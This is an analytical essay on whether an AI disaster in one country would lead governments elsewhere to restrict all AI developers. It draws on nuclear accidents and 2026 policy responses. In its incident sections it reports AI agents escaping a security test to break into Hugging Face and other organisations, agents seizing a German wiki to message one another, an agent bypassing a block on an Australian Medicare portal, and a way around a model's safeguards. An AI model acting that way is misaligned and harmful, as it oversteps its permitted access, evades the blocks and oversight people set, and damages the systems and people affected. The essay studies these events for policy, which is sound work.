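The LessWrong post responds to people who think an AI disaster would change very little. They cite COVID-19, which killed millions of people without persuading governments to take pandemics seriously. The author replies that pandemics are natural, whereas a man-made disaster gives the public, the government and the media "scapegoats and an industry to blame". The author cites Three Mile Island, which has not been conclusively linked to any deaths but which, in the author's account, led to regulation that made new American plants prohibitively expensive. If the media had been able to blame millions of deaths on a big company's AI lab, the author would have expected "a near shutdown of AI research".

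Commenters suggested other reasons for the difference. One was that people react more strongly to deaths that are sudden and could happen to anyone. Another was that preparing for a pandemic costs public money, while regulating an industry mostly slows growth, a loss nobody sees. Both points support the author's view that governments would find it easier to act against AI than against pandemics.

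Three Mile Island is a poor example for this question, though, because in Csereklyei's figures it held back construction in the United States but not in the world as a whole. If an AI disaster followed the same pattern, it would hold back developers in the country where it happened but not those elsewhere.

A better reason to expect general blame is that developers cannot fully explain why their models fail. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book that calls for a halt to frontier AI development, compares AI development with the American space programme. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged insulation on a wire near a leaking coolant line. When an AI model misbehaves, the developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

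After the accident, Western operators could point to Chernobyl's control rods and missing containment and say that their own reactors were different. An AI developer would find that much harder. If nobody knows what went wrong in a rival's model, the developer can't show that its own models are free of the same fault. Tirole's theory predicts that outsiders will judge the whole group in this situation.

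But after an AI disaster, a government can ban the company that failed and leave its competitors alone, because AI developers sell their services across borders under well-known names. Germany didn't have that option after Fukushima. TEPCO ran no plants there, so Germans who wanted their government to act could only demand measures against German operators. A government can also ban all of a country's models, and Washington was already weighing a ban on Chinese models in July 2026. The ability to target bans in this way is probably the most important difference between AI and nuclear power for the idea of a shared fate.

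A targeted ban works less well against models with open weights, which anyone can download, modify and run. If one of these caused a disaster, banning its developer would not remove the copies from other people's computers. A government might then restrict all open models, including those of companies that had no part in the disaster. Many companies would have something to lose. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) reports that 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter in favour of open models on 24 July 2026, and that more than 270 had signed by 3 August. Restrictions could therefore affect everyone who builds or depends on open models, even if developers who keep their models private escaped them.

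### What could governments do?

German regulators could shut reactors because every plant needed a licence and stood on German soil. Whether governments have similar power over AI depends on how much computing hardware a dangerous model needs. A LessWrong commenter points out that bans on strong encryption have failed because anybody can run it. A ban on AI would fail for the same reason if an old laptop were enough. If only very large companies could afford the hardware, regulation might be surprisingly effective. Hatz describes several proposals to control the supply of advanced chips much as governments control the material for nuclear weapons.

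Frontier developers are few and large, which makes them easy to find, but unlike reactors they can move. One commenter expects that a banned company would carry on in secret or relocate to a country with looser rules. Relocating would still delay the company, because it would need to move or replace its staff, investors and data centres. Governments would have less power over models that people had already downloaded than over the next generation, which has yet to be trained.

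Most countries have no frontier developer to restrict, which is a more basic problem. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about Google DeepMind, argues that Europe will have to follow the United States' lead. If he is right, very few governments could restrict frontier developers the way Germany restricted its utilities.

Other countries can still restrict what foreign companies sell. An American developer could lose its European customers because of another company's accident, even if the US government did nothing. Nuclear operators had little reason to fear this, since they sold most of their electricity at home. AI developers therefore face less risk than nuclear operators of restrictions by their own governments, but more risk of restrictions by foreign ones.

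### Would they hold back while rivals press ahead?

Writers on AI risk use "warning shot" for an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future danger plain. Some people who work in AI are counting on one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has repeatedly described a conversation with the chief executive of a leading AI company. According to Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, the executive does not expect effective government intervention before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive regards such a disaster as the best case, because otherwise governments may not intervene until a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe. Explaining this view to NDTV, Russell said such a disaster "would get governments to regulate".

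This is a second-hand account of one unnamed man's opinion. It shows that at least one person with a great deal to lose takes seriously the prospect of regulation after a disaster. But he seems to have been talking about governments in general, and Russell does not say whether the man thinks a disaster in one country would lead another to act. Russell also describes the executives as being in a race that none of them can leave on his own, because investors would dismiss anyone who tried. That gives an executive a reason to believe that only governments can stop him.

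The same race could stop governments from acting. When Germany closed its reactors, it did not have to worry that rivals would gain power over it by keeping theirs. An American president who restricted AI developers would have to assume that Chinese developers might carry on. CNAS warned that an AI disaster could leave the United States behind its competitors. That risk is a good reason to prevent a disaster, but after one it would also be a reason to keep restrictions light.

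Restrictions are harder to impose on a technology with military value. One LessWrong commenter notes that anti-nuclear campaigners aimed much of their pressure at weapons, which largely escaped regulation. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that stops the public from buying powerful chips while the leading labs continue as before.

A disaster might even persuade governments to speed up. The If Anyone Builds It page describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a devastating biological weapon. AI companies could respond that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better "pandemic-defense AI". If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say that the model was too stupid to notice and that the next one should be more intelligent. Similarly, Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, thinks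 Anthropic's warnings about AI should be taken seriously, but worries about their use as cover for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

COVID-19 is a bigger problem for this argument than the LessWrong post suggests. Before the pandemic, some scientists were making viruses more dangerous to study them, and biosecurity experts feared a leak. Nobody has ruled out that COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident. If Anyone Builds It argues that even a remote chance of this was reason enough to ban the riskiest experiments, which few researchers do and which have brought little benefit. Yet in August 2025 this research was continuing largely unhindered around the world, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. The post's author might answer that the public never agreed that a laboratory was to blame. That is a fair reply, but it makes the whole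 argument depend on a clear cause, which many AI disasters would not have.

The same page also gives an example of a harsh response. Terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organised the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the United States later overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq. Some American officials had already wanted to do so, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Similarly, politicians who already wanted to stop the most advanced AI research could use a disaster caused by a much simpler system. Germany's nuclear phase-out fits this pattern, since the country had a strong Green party and an earlier law to return to.

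### When warning shots lead to agreements

Rivals could escape the race by accepting the same restrictions. Disasters have sometimes led to such agreements, even between enemies. Chernobyl led to two treaties within five months, during the Cold War, although Three Mile Island had led to none. Scientists warned in 1974 that common industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, but governments did not agree to limit them until 1987, two years after the Antarctic ozone hole was discovered. By then the American manufacturer DuPont had profitable substitutes and supported the limits. COVID-19 led to a World Health Organization treaty in 2025, but negotiations took more than three years, the treaty cannot be directly enforced, and the United States stayed out.

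These cases suggest five conditions that make an agreement more likely:

| Condition | Chernobyl | A future AI disaster |
|---|---|---|
| An international body with experts whom governments trust | The IAEA, which had the Soviet Union as a member | Nothing comparable |
| A clear cause | Fallout with the signature of a reactor | Clear for some failures, disputed for others |
| Direct harm in several countries | Radioactive dust over much of Europe | Possible |
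| Compatible political interests | All sides wanted to hear about accidents, and Soviet leaders were becoming more open | The United States and China are competing for the lead |
| A remedy that governments can adopt quickly | Duties to notify and assist | Many proposals, but little agreement |

AI clearly fails to meet the first and fourth conditions at present. The list is a rough guide, because it comes from a handful of cases and the conditions overlap. It also explains treaties rather than national restrictions. Germany, for example, needed no international body to close its reactors, and Fukushima had done it no direct harm.

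A country that gives up nuclear power alone mostly bears the consequences itself, but one that restricts AI alone may think it is giving a rival an advantage. The United States and China would therefore probably want some assurance about each other before they accepted severe restrictions. Hatz describes an unpromising precedent, the Baruch Plan, which was an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. One study she reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same study argues that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting such weapons.

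Fear might still overcome the rivalry. Politicians could wait for most past disasters to happen before acting, because their own lives were not at stake. If they came to believe that an uncontrolled AI could kill them too, they might treat it more like the threat of war. But a disaster caused by a fairly primitive system would not necessarily convince them of that. Restrictions seem most likely in countries with no lead in AI to defend, and those countries also have the fewest developers.

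### Would developers police one another?

In October 2026, Bhardwaj applied the nuclear industry's idea to AI in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. He writes that the largest AI companies increasingly understand that they are hostages of one another. He argues that they need to regulate themselves before an accident, such as the loss of a power grid or water system, damages their credibility and brings legal consequences. He thinks they can learn how to do this from the nuclear industry.

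Bhardwaj also uses "hostages" in a different sense from the nuclear one. He says that if one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel compelled to follow. Such a race gives each company a reason to copy the least careful one, whereas American nuclear operators had reason to make one another more careful because they feared shared punishment. AI developers may face both pressures, and whether they police one another will depend largely on which is stronger.

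Trout sees much the same danger. He thinks the nuclear accidents hurt the industry's reputation so badly that they helped anti-nuclear movements in countries such as Germany and Switzerland, and that one careless AI developer could likewise devastate its whole industry. In the extreme case, this would cause a new "AI winter", a long period with little investment or progress. Since competitors would suffer most of the harm, developers face the same free-rider problem as nuclear operators.

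Trout adds that good intentions would not solve the problem. Suppose five developers all want to benefit humanity, but each has a 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one and releasing it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 23%. With ten developers, it is 40%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Developers can reduce it by sharing what they know and checking one another's decisions, much as WANO's members do.

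One objection is that AI developers may benefit from a rival's disaster. German utilities could not win over TEPCO's customers when Fukushima Daiichi failed, but AI developers sell similar products to the same people. In June 2026, during a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, the defence department announced that it would stop relying on one AI provider and use "a diverse suite of AI capabilities" instead. That gave Anthropic's competitors an opportunity. But Fortune (2026) also quotes an analyst who thought this kind of intervention had a "chilling effect" on research, and the article suggests that OpenAI might hesitate before its next release.

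Some invented figures show how the gain could outweigh the threat. Suppose a rival's disaster leads either to a ban on the rival alone, which brings a developer $10 billion of new business, or to restrictions on everyone, which cost the developer $50 billion. The developer loses money on average only if the chance of general restrictions is above one in six. If the chance is 10%, the developer gains $4 billion on average and has no financial reason to prevent the disaster.

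The history of the chemical industry suggests that a company usually loses more than it gains from a rival's accident. Chemical companies also compete for customers, yet Barnett and King found that one firm's accident lowered the share prices of others in the same business. Investors evidently expected the damage to outweigh any new orders. But those accidents rarely led to a ban on one company's products, the outcome that would most help an AI developer's rivals.

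So far, developers have accepted only weak forms of self-policing. Trout thinks their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of several large technology companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised strong internal controls, independent audits and regular cooperation on safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that it has no effective means of enforcement. WANO has the same weakness, whereas INPO has a federal regulator behind it. Trout cites research suggesting that self-regulation lasts only under a constant threat of something stricter. If a government praises self-policing without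 making that threat, companies have much less reason to police themselves.

The industry is also divided about what it should protect itself from. Four days after the letter in favour of open models appeared, employees of frontier AI companies organised another, *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned of the dangers of moving too fast and drew more than 1,300 signatures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators unilaterally, but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. The company also said it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its own research, so it can sincerely want common rules and still race until they exist.

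New companies may be even harder to persuade. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that newcomers to the American nuclear industry are more likely to see INPO as red tape, because they have not yet seen it make plants more reliable. Most AI developers have even less experience of an industry-wide disaster than these newcomers.

Trout would require frontier developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a mutual insurer, which its customers own. American nuclear operators already had insurance from an ordinary company before Three Mile Island, and it did not prevent the accident. The mutual they set up afterwards uses INPO's inspections to help set its premiums. A similar body for AI could require safety measures from every member, and government approval would protect members from competition law, which can make coordination between rivals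 risky. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although it did not fund his research. The proposal is sensible for developers in one country, but an American law could not make a Chinese developer join.

### A power cut in Europe

Suppose an American company's model, working as an agent for electricity companies, disables the power grids of several European countries for a week. People would probably recognise that the model was the cause, because the electricity companies would know which service they had bought. They might disagree about whether hackers had given the model its instructions.

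European governments could suspend that model within days, which might satisfy many voters. Officials would also ask whether other models had similar access to the grid. A ban on all AI agents in control rooms would restrict the whole industry, but other developers would lose only a small part of their business. They would lose far more under a ban on all frontier models, which would also harm the many European businesses that use those models. The narrower ban therefore seems much more likely unless a second model fails or the investigation finds the same fault in several models.

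The US government would face angry allies but few American victims. It might impose new rules on all American developers, or it might treat European bans as an attack on American companies and defend those companies. If it imposed rules, the other American developers would be in much the same position as American nuclear operators after Three Mile Island. One government could punish them all, so they would have a strong reason to police one another.

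The definition of cross-border shared fate also needs some adjustment for AI. A nuclear accident begins at the operator's own plant, under the law of the country that licensed it. In this case, the company that failed is in one country and the damage is in others. The best test is whether the developers who lose money answer to a different government from the company that failed. If a European ban took business from blameless French and American developers, only the French ones would meet this test, even if the American ones lost more.

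### An accident inside China

Suppose a Chinese company's model gives hospitals in China the wrong instructions and thousands of patients die, but nobody outside the country is harmed. Other countries found out about Chernobyl because radioactive dust reached them. A software failure would leave no such evidence abroad, so if the Chinese government concealed the cause, other countries might not learn of it for a long time.

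Even if they did, Western developers and politicians could blame Chinese engineering, censorship or weak regulation, the same kind of easy defence that Western nuclear operators had after Chernobyl. Governments could also ban Chinese models. If the model had open weights, any foreign hospitals running copies would have to stop using it, but that would be a targeted restriction. American leaders might also see the accident as a chance to extend their lead.

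A country may respond to an accident abroad that harms none of its own people, as Germany did after Fukushima. But Germans saw the explosions on television and had reactors of their own nearby. A Chinese accident would be more likely to have a similar effect if there were shocking footage and Western hospitals relied on systems that seemed to work similarly.

Western developers could do little to prevent such an accident. WANO at least had Soviet members from the start, and its reviewers could visit their plants. Hatz's review includes a study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to the study, sharing the more complex technologies requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks revealing sensitive information. AI developers would face that problem with competitors whose government is also a military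 rival.

The following guesses are only meant to show how the two cases differ. Each is the chance that a step happens if the steps above it have happened, and the last step is a broad restriction on blameless developers, not just a rule about grids or hospitals:

| Step | Power cut in Europe | Accident inside China |
|---|---|---|
| People abroad recognise that AI was the cause | 90% | 50% |
| They blame developers in general | 40% | 20% |
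| Their governments can restrict blameless developers | 90% | 90% |
| Their governments choose to | 40% | 10% |
| **All four** | **13%** | **1%** |

In the European case, "abroad" means outside the United States, where the failed developer is based. Better information about the Chinese accident would make little difference. If the chance of recognition rose from 50% to 90%, the total probability would still be below 2%, because the public could blame China and Western governments would have to consider their rivalry with it.

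## How governments have responded to AI incidents in other countries

Governments faced several AI incidents in 2026, though none was a disaster. Models that American companies were testing broke into other organisations' systems, including a government website in Australia. Governments' responses give some idea of whether they restrict only the developer at fault or all developers, and whether an incident in one country leads to restrictions in another.

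### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an American platform where developers store and share AI models, announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent carried out the whole intrusion itself and reached some internal data and credentials, but the company found no sign that it had tampered with its public models. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model the agent used. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). The agent had escaped from a security test for which OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards.

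People knew the cause within a week only because the developer came forward. Hugging Face could not name the model in its announcement, even after reconstructing more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion. If the developer had kept quiet, or if the agent had run on a model that anyone can download, the cause might have remained unknown for much longer.

Some American lawmakers questioned the companies responsible. On 10 August, 29 members of Congress asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to publish the logs. Their letter, on the website of the Office of Rep. Casar, gave him two weeks to explain when OpenAI had learned of the breach and whether Hugging Face had noticed it first. Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents* reports that 22 members sent a separate letter to Anthropic, whose models had broken into three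 other organisations during tests. Anthropic had disclosed this on 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's admission (Fortune, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley told Altman of plans to investigate OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face incident.

Other responses addressed the whole industry. A letter described by Gizmodo cited incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and called for a hearing with the heads of the top American AI companies. Within days of OpenAI's admission, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act". The bill would let US officials order AI companies to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk, according to a Reuters report reprinted by Lieu's office. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought Congress was unlikely to pass any AI safety law before the November election.

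The bill would give officials power over every developer, but they would use it against particular models. A careful developer would lose little unless officials decided that its models had the same fault as a rival's. They might well decide that when nobody can fully explain why a model misbehaved.

American politicians were responding to a domestic incident, much as they had after Three Mile Island. An American company's model had broken into another American company. Only other governments' responses to the incident can test the idea of a shared fate across borders.

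### European rules that were already on the way

On 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's admission, the European Commission started enforcing the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. This was the most visible foreign development, but it was unrelated to the incident. The Commission can now demand documents, test models, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor (2026)). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

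The EU had adopted the law and its timetable in 2024, so OpenAI did not bring this restriction on its competitors, though the dates alone might suggest that it did. According to Tech Policy Press, an association of small technology firms called it "an uncomfortable coincidence" that the intrusion came just before the new powers took effect. In the same article as Anthropic's disclosure, Fortune reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office, but a recruitment of that size must have started earlier.

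The EU's AI Act did affect how Europe handled another incident. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message one another. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI eventually filed a report. A Commission spokesman confirmed the filing and said such reports are "not just a tick-box", but would not say when it had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The rule applies to all large developers, but in this case it led to demands only on the one responsible. Countries that already have such a law may have less need to rush through a new one after an accident.

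### The Australian Medicare portal

Australia is the best example of a government responding to a foreign company's failure. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model by having it research public spending on medicine. When a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the block, read files that were not public and wrote some of its own to the server. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) reports that, as far as anyone knows, no AI agent had broken into a government website before.

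The direct harm was small. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

The delay angered the government more. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August, while reviewing its models' behaviour after the Hugging Face incident. It told Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion, by emailing a public mailbox where researchers report possible security flaws. The message took another five days to reach the national cyber security centre, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman directly and ordered an urgent review.

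On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Companies will have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by a model that its developer did not intend. A new regulator will be able to impose "significant penalties", according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Government experts will test models independently. The review also suggested a criminal offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

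Australia's proposed rules would apply to all AI companies, but OpenAI has so far not been punished. Several Australian experts had called for its prosecution. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law.

But Australia seems to have been preparing AI laws anyway, so at most part of the plan counts as a penalty on blameless companies. The day after the government revealed the breach, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that laws due from 2027 might include a duty to report breaches. The government had also just refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright rules on training data, so relations were already tense. As in Germany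 in 2011, the breach strengthened people who already wanted to act.

Much of the cost to companies would also reflect learning from the breach, which showed that they could decide for themselves whether to tell Australia what their agents had done. The nearest nuclear parallel is the treaty on early notification that states adopted five months after Chernobyl. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a reporting law, so they presumably did not expect it to cost them much. The proposed offence would even favour careful developers, because a company that had taken reasonable precautions would not be guilty, whereas German operators could not prevent the closure of their plants by showing that they had taken such precautions.

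The plan only partly fits the definition of a cross-border shared fate. OpenAI and Anthropic both answer to the US government, so any burden on Anthropic stays within one country's industry. A French or Australian developer that had to pay for new tests would be a better example. Australia was also the victim, so its position was more like that of Sweden, where fallout from Chernobyl landed, than that of Germany after Fukushima.

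### When people use AI to attack

Governments have responded differently to incidents in which a person set the AI to work than to those that began in a developer's test. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was increasing the scale and speed of cyber threats. They advised the organisations under threat to strengthen basic security, as summarised in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026).

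The agencies thought this was urgent because AI was shortening the time between finding a security flaw and using it in an attack. An organisation's view of its own risks could therefore be out of date within months.

The warning did not restrict any developer, which supports the view that people are less inclined to blame AI companies when they can blame a criminal. Restrictions may also have been impractical, since a government cannot recall an open model that attackers have already downloaded.

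Governments have also responded to very small incidents with advice. In August 2026 an AI assistant in Australia booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) used the incident to remind people that agents may find shortcuts nobody approved. Three months later the Australian government announced a regulator after an intrusion into its own computers. The intrusion had done little more damage than the gym incident, but the company involved had been slow to tell the government about it.

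### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In the harshest measure of 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its new model, Claude Fable 5, and the related but more restricted Mythos 5. No disaster had prompted the order, which came three days after Fable 5's release and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for everyone, including American customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

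The US government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that researchers at Amazon had used the model to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that nobody had shown it a harmful result, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt" new releases by all frontier developers.

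The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on its future models. The Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its promises.

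The order named only Anthropic, but OpenAI also had to wait. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to customers the government had approved. OpenAI called this arrangement voluntary, while Anthropic had disputed its order and had no choice (Roytburg and Nolan (2026), *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The general launch followed on 9 July, after more government testing. A White House official said that companies needed no permission and that the timing rested "entirely with the companies" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

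There is only weak evidence that OpenAI's delay was a loss that spread from Anthropic. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been working with the government on the release since before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. President Trump had also signed an order on 2 June creating a voluntary scheme for the government to see powerful models early. Officials' worry about what both companies' models could do in cyberattacks probably explains both delays. The dispute with Anthropic may still have made OpenAI more willing to agree to a request it openly disliked.

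The episode shows that a government can act against its own developers very quickly. Anthropic received its letter at 5.21 p.m. and announced the shutdown of a model with hundreds of millions of users the same day. Germany took three days after the Fukushima accident began to announce a moratorium on reactors it had licensed. The episode is much weaker evidence that Washington would restrict its developers while China continued to advance, because rivalry with other states was a reason for the order, which was meant to keep the models away from foreigners.

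Foreign users lost a service because of a decision their own governments had no part in. Some European lawmakers called this an American "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then told US diplomats to push back against such talk, according to an article reprinted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Around the same time, Lieu was proposing a law with the name "kill switch". If other countries respond by building their own models, future governments will have more domestic developers to protect and perhaps to punish.

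### The culprit or the industry?

| Event in 2026 | Where the harm occurred | Who responded | Response | Targeted or industry-wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaks into Hugging Face | United States | US lawmakers | Letters and a planned inquiry | Targeted |
| | | US lawmakers | Bill allowing officials to shut down dangerous models | Industry-wide, proposed |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | Outside organisations' systems | US lawmakers | Separate letter to Anthropic | Targeted |
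| OpenAI agents take over a wiki | Germany | European Commission | Handled OpenAI's incident report under the AI Act | Targeted, under an existing rule for large developers |
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal | Australia | Australian government | Regulator, reporting duty and penalties | Industry-wide, planned for 2027 |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Many countries | Five Eyes agencies | Advice to possible victims | Neither |
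| Way around Fable 5's safeguards | None disclosed | US government | Export controls for 18 days | Targeted, with a separate request to OpenAI |

So far governments have questioned the company at fault and proposed rules for the whole industry. The only measure that took a product off the market was a targeted one by the developer's own government. The industry-wide rules are still proposals, and would require companies to report, submit to tests and take precautions. They resemble the stress tests after Fukushima much more than Germany's reactor closures.

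The general rules are also weaker evidence of collective blame than they seem. Parliaments normally write safety laws for a whole industry, because a law against one company would look arbitrary and the next incident might involve a different company. Australia's plan would be hard to explain as punishment of Anthropic for what OpenAI did. Germany's phase-out, by contrast, closed plants that the government's own experts had found better protected than Fukushima Daiichi.

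In none of these cases did a government restrict blameless developers at home because of an incident that harmed only people abroad, as Germany did with its nuclear operators after Fukushima. The European Commission's new powers are the closest match in timing, but the EU had decided on them two years earlier. The lack of such a case is the most relevant finding for a developer wondering whether a rival's mistake in another country will cost it money, though it is based on a single year of incidents, most of which involved hacking.

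### How much small incidents can show

A defender of the shared-fate argument can reply that these events were all far less serious than Chernobyl, and that governments that responded mildly to them may still respond harshly to a disaster. The Medicare agent read some statistics and file names, and Albanese called the direct implications minor.

The nuclear record supports this reply. Three Mile Island did not hold back reactor construction around the world, and someone who had studied only foreign reactions to it in 1985 would have wrongly concluded that operators had little to fear from accidents abroad. Chernobyl happened a year later and did hold back construction worldwide.

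A government's mild response to a minor incident can be weak evidence of how it would respond to a disaster, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20% of governments would restrict all developers after a disaster. Suppose also that 60% of those governments, and 50% of the others, would propose new general rules after a minor incident. Seeing a government propose such rules would then raise the probability that it would restrict all developers after a disaster from 20% to only 23%. If just 10% of the other governments would propose such rules, the probability would rise to 60%. The smaller increase is more realistic because general rules are an ordinary way to deal with a new risk.

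Small incidents are more informative about the practical steps that would come before any restriction. They suggest that a developer can identify its own model's part in an intrusion but may take weeks to tell the victim. They also show which laws and regulators governments will have when something worse happens. The AI Act, Australia's planned regulator and the American bill, if Congress passes it, could make a harsh response quicker, as Germany's 2002 law did after Fukushima. An emergency power that officials meant for one dangerous model could also apply to several.

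Some people who build and study AI already fear that larger event. Spider's Web's *Boją się katastrofy AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (2026), an article on a Polish technology site, reports that around a major conference in 2026, researchers from both sides of the Pacific warned of an AI "Chernobyl moment" that the world cannot afford. Many of them are also uneasy about the race between the United States and China. Their agreement matters because scientists who already know and trust one another could help two suspicious governments establish what went wrong after an accident. But governments decide whether to restrict an industry, and that same summer the American government was more concerned with keeping its best models out of Chinese hands.
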